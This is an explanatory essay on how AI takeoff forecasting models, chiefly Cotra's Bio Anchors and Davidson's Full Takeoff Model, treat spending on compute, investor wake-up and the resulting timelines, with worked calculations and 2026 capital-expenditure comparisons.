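# How Models of AI Takeoff Treat Investment: Spending on Compute, the Wake-Up of Investors, and the Dates That Follow

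## How spending enters a model of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it. A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how long that transition will take. A one-year takeoff leaves much less time than a ten-year takeoff to notice dangers, test safeguards or pass laws. Compute-based models start from the observation that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. Compute costs money, so modelers have to assume a spending path, which is the amount the world will spend on compute each year.

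Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The measure therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not firms and regulators have allowed it. Davidson trusts his forecasts of capability more than his forecasts of economic impact, which need further assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into workplaces.

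### The identity

The core of the calculation goes back to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, which estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI. It concerns the largest training run, meaning the biggest single computation in which a developer produces a new AI system. In symbols:

E = S × H × A

- E is the effective compute in the largest training run: the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers would have needed to reach the same capabilities with the algorithms of 2020.
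- S is the number of dollars spent on compute for that run.
- H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, which rises as chips improve.
- A is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020. If today's algorithms need half as many FLOP as those of 2020 for the same result, A equals 2.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives a rule for growth rates:

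g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(A)

The length of takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed, g(E). The distance is the effective compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the AI at the end of takeoff than the AI at the start.

The rates add up exactly only if they are continuous growth rates. A quantity with a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, while one with an ordinary yearly rate g multiplies by (1 + g)^t. The two nearly agree for small rates, but AI forecasts often use large ones. Davidson guesses, for example, that spending on the largest run will at first grow at 97% once investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. As a continuous rate, 97% multiplies spending by e^0.97, or about 2.6, in a year, whereas an ordinary yearly rate of 97% would slightly less than double it.

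His first worked example uses round numbers. Suppose that the AI at the end of takeoff would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and the AI at the start 10^30. The gap is six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. Let S grow at 30%, and H and A at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110%, roughly tripling every year, and the crossing takes

ln(1,000,000) / 1.1 = 13.8 / 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years.

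Treating the same three inputs as ordinary yearly percentages gives growth by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.55 a year, and a result of 14.8 years. Adding them first and treating the 110% total as a yearly percentage gives 18.6 years.

Spending supplies 30 of the 110 percentage points. If S stayed flat while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the crossing would take about 17 years, so a model has to include the spending path. The size of the gap is at least as uncertain. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he would not be surprised by one or by eight. At a steady 110%, the crossing would take about 2 years at the low end of that range and about 17 at the high end.

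### Money also works through research

In Bio Anchors, H and A follow trends that Cotra sets in advance, so money matters only through S. Davidson changed this. In his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, research budgets drive the improvement of chips and algorithms, using a standard relation from growth economics:

g(H) = r × g(R)

Here R is all the research spending on chips accumulated to date, adjusted for inflation, and r is the return to it. For graphics processors, the type of chip on which developers train most AI, Davidson found that R grew 5.4% a year between 2006 and 2022, while FLOP per dollar grew 28% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5.2, which means that FLOP per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of R. For algorithms he uses an r of 1.25, based on much more limited data. A spending path in this model therefore consists of three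 paths, for compute, chip research and algorithm research. Davidson describes his estimates of how they will grow as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and that description seems right.

He also treats dollars spent on compute as if they were a count of chips, which ignores the possibility that buyers bid up the price of a chip of given quality. This simplification matters to anyone putting company accounts into the identity, because actual budgets include such price rises. In April, Meta raised its planned capital expenditure (capex) for 2026 to as much as $145 billion, in part because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. To the extent that a bigger budget only covers higher prices, S rises, H falls in proportion, and effective compute stays the same.

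### What counts as AI spending

S is the cost of compute for one training run. Spending figures in the news nearly always measure something else, and these measures differ by factors of ten or more.

Davidson cites an estimate of about $10 million for PaLM, a Google language model that was the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022. His median guess for the largest run of 2030 was about $4 billion. When he wrote, the whole AI chip market was probably about $20 billion, and total semiconductor sales were $550 billion. Those figures are now badly out of date. Amazon alone reported $77.3 billion of capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a comparison of the large data-centre companies on the German stock-analysis site Aktiencheck.

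Spending on one training run can grow much faster than the world's total spending on compute, because developers can also raise the share of all compute that goes into the largest run. The 97% above adds Davidson's guess of 22% for growth in the world's supply of chips to his guess of 75% for growth in the largest run's share of it. He puts the limit on that share at about a tenth of the world's compute, and once a run reaches it, S can grow no faster than total spending. Replacing workers takes chips to run AI systems as well as to train them, so a model that predicts the date of full automation has to track total compute alongside E.

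Confusing spending on one training run with spending on all compute can make forecasts look further apart than they are. Bio Anchors caps spending on a single run at 1% of US GDP, about 0.25% of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year). The Full Takeoff Model lets spending on all compute rise to 10% of GWP, forty times as much. If one run can take at most a tenth of that total, the Full Takeoff Model allows about 1% of GWP for the run, four times the Bio Anchors cap.

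Most commentary uses hyperscaler capex, which is what the largest cloud and data-centre companies spend on long-lived assets. This measure is both too broad and too narrow to stand for spending on AI compute. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, count Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and point out that these firms' capex before the boom also paid for retail warehouses, logistics, offices and older cloud services. The count also omits xAI and four smaller data-centre owners, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from one of those smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, the rent appears in the hyperscaler's operating expenses and the chips appear in CoreWeave's capex, so an analyst can add the two firms' capex without double counting.

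Investment in information technology as a whole is an even broader category, which includes the computers, software and network equipment that every business buys. Much of it has no connection with AI, so even a large change in the total can be weak evidence about training runs.

### Yearly flows and installed stocks

Capex is a flow, an amount spent per year. The compute available on a given day depends on a stock, all the chips that firms have installed and not yet retired. If chip production grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and a modeller can use one as a stand-in for the other. This shortcut fails when growth speeds up, which is the case that matters most in takeoff.

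Suppose that chip production has long grown at 20% a year and that chips never wear out. The stock of chips then equals five years of current production. If growth in production suddenly jumps to 60%, the stock is growing at only 29% a year later and at 45% after three years. Davidson includes this lag between growth in production and growth in the stock in the Full Takeoff Model, and finds that it makes takeoff slightly slower. The lag is longer for research, where the existing stock is decades of accumulated work. Davidson calculates that if annual spending on chip research began to grow faster only at the start of takeoff, FLOP per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new pace of improvement.

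### A share of what?

Modellers usually state spending as a share of output, because a ceiling in dollars would mean little once AI has enlarged the economy. The share depends heavily on whose spending is counted and which measure of output it is divided by, as the figures for 2026 show.

After the third-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $730 billion of capex for the year, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. In April, Business Standard put the upper end of the same four firms' plans at $725 billion. Adding Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius raises the $730 billion to about $973 billion, although SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and Oracle's figure covers a fiscal year that ends in May 2027. To compare this spending with the size of the economy, Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of about $31.5 trillion in 2026 and US private fixed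 investment (what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment and software) of about $5.5 trillion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), projects GWP of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels between countries.

| Denominator, 2026 | Four firms ($730 billion) | Eight firms ($973 billion) |
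|---|---|---|
| US private fixed investment | 13% | 18% |
| US GDP | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GWP at market exchange rates | 0.58% | 0.77% |
| GWP at purchasing power parity | 0.33% | 0.44% |

One year's building programme can be correctly calculated as a third of a percent of output or as more than 3%. The share of US GDP is flawed because the numerator includes these firms' spending worldwide, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, while the denominator covers only US output. It is still useful for comparing the programme with earlier American investment booms. For a takeoff model, the share of GWP at market exchange rates is better, because firms buy chips at world prices and the models' own ceilings mostly refer to world output. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP at those rates, so dividing a share of US GDP by four gives the approximate share of GWP.

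Bio Anchors caps spending on a single training run at one percent of US GDP, which is now about $315 billion. The four firms' capex is more than twice that, but the cap still holds, because nobody has spent anything like $315 billion on one run. Judging whether the growth of capex since 2024 is the surge that some of these models predict requires the whole series, not just one year.

### Five views of the spending path

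Forecasters can accept the arithmetic above and still disagree about how S will change. Cotra's Bio Anchors extends a trend in which the cost of the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. Davidson expects a wake-up, after which spending rises about as fast as the world can make chips and direct them to AI. In GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, a planner foresees the returns to automation and chooses investment to maximise welfare over a lifetime. Wachter and Wachter treat today's capital spending as a bet by firms that have seen one jump in AI productivity and expect a 50% chance, in each of two years, of another jump of the same size. The remaining view is that investors lose patience or run out of money before AI delivers transformative returns, so S stops growing or falls, and any further progress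 has to come from better chips and algorithms.

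## First view: spending follows a trend up to a ceiling

The simplest way to model spending is to set its path before the model runs. The modeller looks at how fast spending has grown, decides how long that growth can last, and enters a figure for each year. Economists call such an input exogenous because nothing that happens in the model can change it, including how much AI earns.

### Cotra's path

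*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, models spending this way. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's spending path starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. The doubling every two and a half years that Davidson describes is growth of 32% a year. If US GDP grows 3% a year from its present size, spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP after about 23 years, in the late 2040s.

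Cotra seems to have based the doubling time more on judgment than on past spending. She appears to have estimated what companies would pay for a whole project to build transformative AI, and then how much of that would go to compute for the final training run. This gave her a doubling time of about two years until 2040, with slower growth afterwards as spending neared the ceiling.

Cotra's forecast runs to 2100, so it needs a ceiling on spending. Without one, the cost of a single training run would overtake US GDP in the 2060s. Her ceiling of 1% of GDP is a little above the largest American precedents. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and NASA received about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. Those shares paid for entire programmes, while Cotra's 1% covers only the compute for one training run.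 A developer at her ceiling would also be paying for staff, experiments and the chips that serve customers, so its total budget would be well above 1%.

When Cotra released the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and said that many of the inputs had not been estimated precisely.

### How the path has fared

The cost of the largest training runs has grown much faster than 32% a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), according to the abstract that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The cost therefore doubled every nine and a half months. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

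So Cotra's path started too high and then grew too slowly. Epoch's trend, which reaches $1 billion in 2027, implies about $170 million in 2025, a sixth of her figure for that year. If the trend continues at the same pace, spending will reach 1% of US GDP around 2034, more than a decade earlier than on her path. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the exact ceiling for any forecast about the next ten years.

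This seems at odds with Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay that judges Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on willingness to spend. The essay compares their assumptions with Epoch's data, using a review of Davidson's model by John Crox. On its figures, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms supplying a factor of about 1.3, which leaves 2.8 for compute itself. Cotra's path after 2025 yields only about 1.7, because spending doubles every two and a half years and the price per FLOP halves in the same time. The verdict presumably concerns the steep climb to $1 billion that she expected before 2025, and is little evidence about the slow trend she projected afterwards.

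The essay is more convincing about why the forecast as a whole was wrong. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone, the input she said she had spent the least time on, would have brought her model very close to current forecasts.

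Her own revisions did not depend on higher spending either. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040, although she had become slightly less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025.

### From dollars to compute

Some later models keep investment as an explicit input. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines projected investment with projections for algorithms and for the supply and price of compute. Several of the most recent models use compute as the input instead of dollars, which merges S and H into one number.

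The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two versions of such an input. It released the first, the *Compute Forecast*, in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast projected that through December 2027 the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

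The second, slower version is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will take over AI research. It takes the leading project's compute and human workforce from series that the modellers set in advance. The modellers expect growth to slow at some point, and see a significant chance that it will slow soon, as developers run into limits on chip production, investment, energy or recruitment. The series for compute and labour are lower than in the group's earlier model, and together they delay by about a year the date at which AI can fully take over coding.

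METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that gives the best numerical guide to when this slowdown comes. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly multiple then falls in a straight line from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, which METR describes as an approximation of the AI Futures series after 2030. Growth in the full model thus slows markedly around 2030 and keeps slowing for decades, but compute never stops growing.

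The AI Futures Project may since have become more pessimistic about compute growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says that the group's forthcoming work has global compute growing more slowly than the group forecast in 2025. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in compute will fall from a factor of about 2.2 today to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because there will be too few of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. METR's series doesn't slow that much until 2058. Between 2030 and 2035, it multiplies compute by about 28, whereas steady growth by a factor of 1.25 a year would multiply it by about 3. Part of the gap may arise because Europe 2031's forecast covers the whole world and METR's covers a leading developer, which can grow faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

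A shortage of machinery sets the ceiling in the Europe 2031 forecast, as a share of GDP did in Bio Anchors. Money could still affect the supply of compute, since higher chip prices would encourage suppliers to build more capacity, but a modeller who enters compute as a fixed series has already assumed the size of that effect.

### Compute that grows whatever the lab does

Two 2026 papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, use the assumption in its purest form. Both concern pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development to leave more time for safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan asks how much faster competing labs move than they would under a common rule. Installed compute follows

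K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt), with g = ln 2 / 6 per month,

so it doubles every six months. Gan lists this growth rate as an assumption, and the equation has no term for revenue or investment. In Gan's words, installed compute "keeps growing whatever the lab does".

The inputs described so far compare as follows, with growth expressed as a yearly multiple.

| Source | Input | Growth at first | Growth later |
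|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Spending on the largest run | 1.32 | 1.03 at the ceiling |
| AI 2027 | Leading company's compute | 3.4 | Series ends in December 2027 |
| METR | Compute for AI development | 2.6 until 2029 | 2 in 2030, falling to 1.25 in 2058 |
| Europe 2031 | Global AI compute | 2.2 | 1.25 by 2031 |
| Gan | A lab's installed compute | 4 | No slowdown |

Gan's growth rate affects the results directly. In the model, a lab's speed is proportional to the square root of the compute it gives to capability research, multiplied by a term that rises as its AI becomes better at research. Takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab at full speed, with half its compute in capability research, gets through takeoff in 18 months. Halving that share lengthens takeoff to only 22.1 months, because the slower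 lab reaches each later stage with more chips. If compute stood still and the full-speed takeoff still took 18 months, the same cut would lengthen it to 18 × √2, or about 25.5 months. Fixed growth in compute therefore removes almost half of the delay that slowing down would otherwise cause.

The assumption that someone will always pay for the next doubling of compute becomes hard to believe over longer periods. Under Gan's common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months, during which compute that doubles every six months grows by a factor of about 2,900. Even if a dollar bought ten times as many FLOP by the end, a lab that started out spending $10 billion a year would be spending about $2.9 trillion a year, or 9% of today's US GDP. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the 69-month figure still depends on this assumption.

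The other paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), relies on the same growth for its main policy. A lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Following that path would take half the lab's compute at the outset but only an eighth a year later, because compute quadruples in a year. At Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, the cheapest version of this policy has the lab do only safety research for seven and a half months. The lab serves no customers in that period, yet its compute grows 2.4-fold. Gan counts the lost services as a cost to customers, about 4% of their value over five years, but the lost sales do not slow the lab's chip purchases.

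Gan cites the growth of compute in training runs since the early 2010s as evidence for the doubling time. Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips, so this evidence may overstate how fast installed compute grows. Recent construction does offer some support for the doubling time. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, the largest data centre at each date may not grow at the same rate as any one lab's total compute.

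### Why modellers keep the trend, and what it leaves out

Modellers use a fixed series partly because it needs few assumptions. METR's model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and still gives broadly similar results. A model in which investors react to AI's earnings needs further parameters for what investors expect, how patient they are and how quickly builders can turn their money into data centres. Modellers have little data to estimate any of these because AI has not yet automated much work.

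A simple exponential trend also fits past growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* compared it with three alternatives: growth that sped up at some date, a sudden jump, and a hyperbola, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. None fitted robustly better. Past growth already includes whatever investors did in response to earlier successes, so a modeller who extends the trend in effect assumes that they will keep responding in much the same way.

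The assumption that spending follows a trend is weakest in the middle of takeoff. AI that could do half of all cognitive work would be worth far more than any AI that investors have paid for so far, and a trend fitted to earlier years doesn't include how investors would respond to that difference. Davidson's wake-up is an attempt to model that response.

Spending can also fall below the trend. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds it feasible for compute and investment to keep growing exponentially until 2030, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break. A fixed spending series can include a slowdown, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how one would affect AI progress.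 But the modeller has to choose when the slowdown happens, and that choice does not depend on how well AI is selling.

METR acknowledges that both its own model and the AI Futures Model leave out feedback from the wider economy. The best defence of this omission is that the feedback may arrive too late to matter. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, and software research can speed up without waiting for new factories. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates AI revenue, but as a separate check on its dates.

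The defence works better for a takeoff of months than for one of several years. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, adjusts the model's output by hand for things it omits, including the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He says these have longer lead times than software research, but thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. The model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) within one year, and Lifland raises it to 30%. He raises the chance of the same transition within three years from 43% to 60%, and gives the missing hardware and economic automation as a main reason for the larger change.

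## Second view: spending jumps once AI's potential is recognised

Davidson doubts that spending during takeoff will follow the trend of earlier years. When he wrote, most of the people who control large budgets had not acted on AI's potential value, and he expects spending to accelerate once they do. In his Full Takeoff Model, he specifies exactly what triggers this wake-up and what follows from it, so readers can work out how much the model's results depend on it.

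### Tens of trillions against tens of billions

The case for a wake-up is that investment in AI was small compared with what AI could add to the economy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, argues that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. Investment in AI software and hardware was then in the tens of billions.

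He gets the larger amount in more than one way. He believes that AI able to do all cognitive work would make GWP grow by at least 30% a year, and that weaker AI could double GWP several times over. With GWP at about $85 trillion, even one doubling would add about $80 trillion a year. A more cautious calculation uses wages. Workers earn about half of a world GDP of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that did 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* values the same AI at about $20 trillion a year because it assumes that workers move to the remaining 80% of tasks, which then get 25% more labour, and that output rises in proportion.

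The smaller amount is a rough estimate. Davidson put research on AI chips at a few billion dollars a year. He multiplied DeepMind's budget of about $1 billion by 10 to 100 to guess that the field spent $10 billion to $100 billion on software staff. He says he hadn't looked into these numbers closely, but the difference between the two amounts is so large that an error of a factor of three would hardly matter.

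Davidson concludes that governments, chipmakers and investors were badly underrating AI, even though they knew it was strategically important. They will realise this, at the latest, when AI is producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, but he thinks impressive demonstrations will probably convince them much earlier.

This is a good argument that spending would rise, but a weaker one about how much. The tens of trillions are what AI would be worth to everybody, but investors would get only the part that companies can charge for and keep. Investors in 2022 may have spent little because they thought the returns were distant or hard to capture, and they could have been right about that without underrating AI. Spending has since risen sharply, as Davidson expected, though the present boom may or may not be the wake-up he described.

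### What triggers it

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, and from that the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. When this percentage passes a threshold, investment starts to grow faster. Davidson's best guess for the threshold is 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The simulation therefore determines the year of the wake-up, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* plots a range of possible years.

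Davidson estimates that AI that automates 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world GDP, so 6% corresponds to about $3 trillion. These figures assume that firms use AI wherever it is profitable, so they could be far higher than actual earnings from AI. Investors in the model therefore respond to a quantity that real investors can't observe and would have to infer from demonstrations, test results and early sales.

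The wake-up comes when AI can do 6% of tasks, before takeoff starts at 20%. The model's code calculates the training compute needed for each level of automation from the requirement for full automation and the effective compute gap. With Davidson's best guesses of 10^36 FLOP for the requirement and four orders of magnitude for the gap, AI can do 6% of tasks at roughly 5 × 10^30 FLOP and 20% at 10^32 FLOP, which is about 1.3 orders of magnitude more. Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year just after the wake-up, so investment would have been surging for nearly two years when takeoff began.

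The formula ties the compute required for easy tasks to the compute required for the hardest ones. Suppose a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks a thousandfold, to 10^39 FLOP, and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The formula stretches the whole curve, so the requirement for 6% of tasks falls about tenfold. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier in the simulation, although the user has learned nothing new about the easy tasks. The date of the wake-up is therefore less certain than the 6% threshold suggests, even for someone who accepts that threshold.

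Users can try a different threshold by copying and editing the spreadsheet that supplies the inputs to Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for the simulation. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft suggested making the wake-up the default start of takeoff, so that readers would have one fewer concept to track. This would change only the definition of takeoff, but with the best-guess inputs it would make takeoff nearly two years longer.

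### What changes afterwards

Spending itself does not jump in the model. Its growth rate does, and by very different amounts for different kinds of spending.

World spending on compute grows at 22% a year after the wake-up, doubling about every three years. Davidson bases this rate on how fast industries have managed to expand production, because he thinks the constraint by then will be chip factories rather than buyers' willingness to pay. Growth continues until compute takes 10% of GWP. To set this ceiling, he starts from the roughly 60% of GDP that goes to wages, because AI doing the work of human brains might earn a similar share. He then cuts it to 10% because running AI involves other costs and a shortage of physical inputs could limit what AI earns.

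The largest run's share of the world's chips grows faster, at 75% a year, which brings the initial growth in spending on the run to 97% a year.

Research budgets respond less. Annual growth in spending on chip research rises from about 4% to 17%, and on software research from about 20% to 25%. With Davidson's return of 1.25 for software, the software increase adds only about six percentage points to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The increase in chip research would eventually have a much larger effect, but only after a long lag. Most of the early acceleration therefore comes from devoting a larger share of chips to a single training run.

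Davidson worries that this treatment of chip research is too conservative, because budgets might also make a one-time jump. If annual spending has long grown at 5%, accumulated spending equals 20 years of spending at the current rate. Doubling the annual budget overnight would raise the growth rate of accumulated spending from 5% to 10%, which would take about eight years if the budget merely started growing at 17%. Developers would have a strong reason to pay for such a jump. A firm about to spend $1 trillion on compute for one run could instead spend $500 billion on research that doubled FLOP per dollar, then buy the same compute with the remaining $500 billion. Davidson is unsure, though, whether the field could use so much money productively.

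The wake-up also quickly raises the share of the world's compute that runs AI systems on software research, up to a cap of about 20%.

### Why the fast phase ends

The fast phase ends when the largest run reaches its limit of about a tenth of the world's annual compute. A developer would reach that limit by using 30% of the world's compute for four months, which Davidson already considers somewhat aggressive.

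To see how far away this was, he used an estimate by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Running all the world's separate graphics processors for a year would yield about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^29 if the weaker processors in phones and similar devices were included. A tenth of these amounts is 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest publicly known run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so runs could grow by three to four orders of magnitude using only existing chips.

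Davidson expected developers to use up much of this room well before takeoff. He thought that by 2030 spending on the largest training run would grow about 400-fold and the world's relevant computing capacity about fivefold. The run's share of that capacity would therefore grow 80-fold, or nearly two orders of magnitude, leaving room for one or two more. If takeoff starts before 2030, up to three might remain. The median in the simulation is about one order of magnitude, and Davidson holds the share constant from 2030 until the wake-up.

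At 75% a year, the share takes about three years to grow by one order of magnitude. After that, only new chips, better chips and better algorithms add to effective compute, and Davidson's estimate of its growth drops from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.4. This simple version of the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to research:

| Effective compute gap | No room for the share to grow | One order of magnitude of room | Two orders of magnitude of room |
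|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude | 5 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Four orders of magnitude | 10 years | 8 years | 6 years |

If the gap is small, all of takeoff can happen during the fast phase. Davidson gives an extreme case in which one buyer makes a deal for most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. That buyer could make the largest training run a hundred times bigger and cross a gap of two orders of magnitude almost at once.

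One way to rule this out is to enlarge training runs early, while AI is still weak, so that there is no room to enlarge them further when takeoff starts. Davidson notes this option but doesn't recommend it. Bigger runs now might cause the wake-up and bring full automation forward by many years, leaving less time to prepare.

With the best-guess inputs, some of the available growth in the largest run's share happens between the wake-up and the start of takeoff. In nearly two years of growth at 75%, the share rises about fourfold. That is 0.6 of the single order of magnitude available, so less than half of it remains when AI reaches 20% of tasks. Davidson's hand calculation leaves the full order of magnitude for takeoff and gives about eight years. His simulation gives about twelve when he leaves out AI's help with research, perhaps partly because some of the growth has already happened before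 takeoff starts.

### Conflicting numbers

The *Takeoff speeds report* is a working draft, and some of its numbers contradict each other or the published summary.

| Input | Draft | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on all compute spending | 10% of GWP in one line, 30% in others | 10%, implied by the ceiling on the largest run |
| Ceiling on the largest run | 3% of GWP | 1% |
| Ceiling on chip research | 3% of GWP | 1% |
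| Growth of the largest run's share | 75% in one place, 110% in another | 72%, also described as tripling each year |
| Room for that share to grow | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, or 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 by 2030 |

The reviewer thought that Davidson had written the sections "organically" over time, each within a slightly different framework. That would explain why the draft gives the ceiling as 10% and then immediately asks "Why 30%?" The draft goes on to explain how Davidson arrived at 10%, so the 30% looks like a leftover from an earlier version. The ceilings on the largest run and on chip research also fell by a factor of three between the draft and the summary, which fits with him having lowered all three together. The model's ceiling is therefore almost certainly 10%.

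The choice has little effect on the results, because the simulation usually reaches full automation before spending gets to 10% of GWP. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is now 0.58% of GWP. If it grew at 22% a year and the world economy at 3%, it would reach the ceiling in about 15 years.

The growth of the largest run's share matters more. A continuous rate of 72% would double the share each year, while tripling it would take 110%. Davidson's estimates of overall speed show that he used the lower rate in the simple calculation. When the share stops growing, the speed falls by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which matches a rate of about 70%. At 110% the fall would be nearly 0.5. Tripling better describes total spending on the largest run, which grows about 2.6-fold a year when the share grows at 72% and the supply of chips at 22%.

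At 110%, room for a tenfold increase lasts about two years instead of three. That difference is small compared with Davidson's uncertainty. He could imagine developers raising the share a hundredfold in one year with enough effort, or needing four years to raise it tenfold.

### Investors who never count their profits

The Full Takeoff Model does not represent firms deciding whether a training run will pay for itself. Asked about profit incentives, Davidson called their absence "a significant weakness of the report". He gave the example of AI firms that struggle to capture the value they create, and so can't raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors and governments have recognised AI's potential.

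In the simple calculation, if spending on the largest run stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the pace Davidson expects, effective compute would grow by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude would then take about 13 years to cross instead of eight. Research budgets would probably shrink too, so 13 years may be an underestimate.

The best defence of leaving profits out is Davidson's claim that factories will limit the supply of compute after the wake-up. If buyers want more chips than anyone can make, the growth of production determines the growth of spending, however much more they would have paid. The argument requires only that AI's expected earnings comfortably exceed its costs.

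When AI reaches the trigger, revenue may not cover capex. AI that could automate 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable. If capex were then at the $730 billion that the four companies plan for 2026, the industry would have to turn about a quarter of that potential value into revenue to cover capex, before paying for staff or electricity. The required share of the actual value would be higher, because firms would not yet be using AI everywhere it was profitable. By the start of takeoff two years later, the potential value would be about $10 trillion a year. Capex growing at 22% a year would then be about $1.1 trillion, or 11% of the potential value.

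These calculations are rough, because not all of the capex is for AI and data centres last for more than a year. But they suggest that the model's lack of a profit motive matters most around the wake-up, when spending has to accelerate ahead of earnings, and less once AI is doing a fifth of cognitive work. The wake-up is also when the model depends most on investors' behaviour. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), includes investment decisions and makes it more expensive to expand compute quickly.

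A related problem is that the wake-up is permanent. AI in the model does not lose abilities, so once it has passed 6% the higher growth rates continue until spending reaches a ceiling. The model links AI's success to spending in only one way. Budgets are shares of GDP, so if AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. Disappointing sales, expensive credit and falling share prices have no effect on spending.

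### One switch for everybody

Davidson lists the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries as those who have to wake up to AI's potential. They probably won't all do so in the same month. Different evidence may also convince each of them, since a cloud company can watch its own sales while a defence ministry may care more about what a rival country has built.

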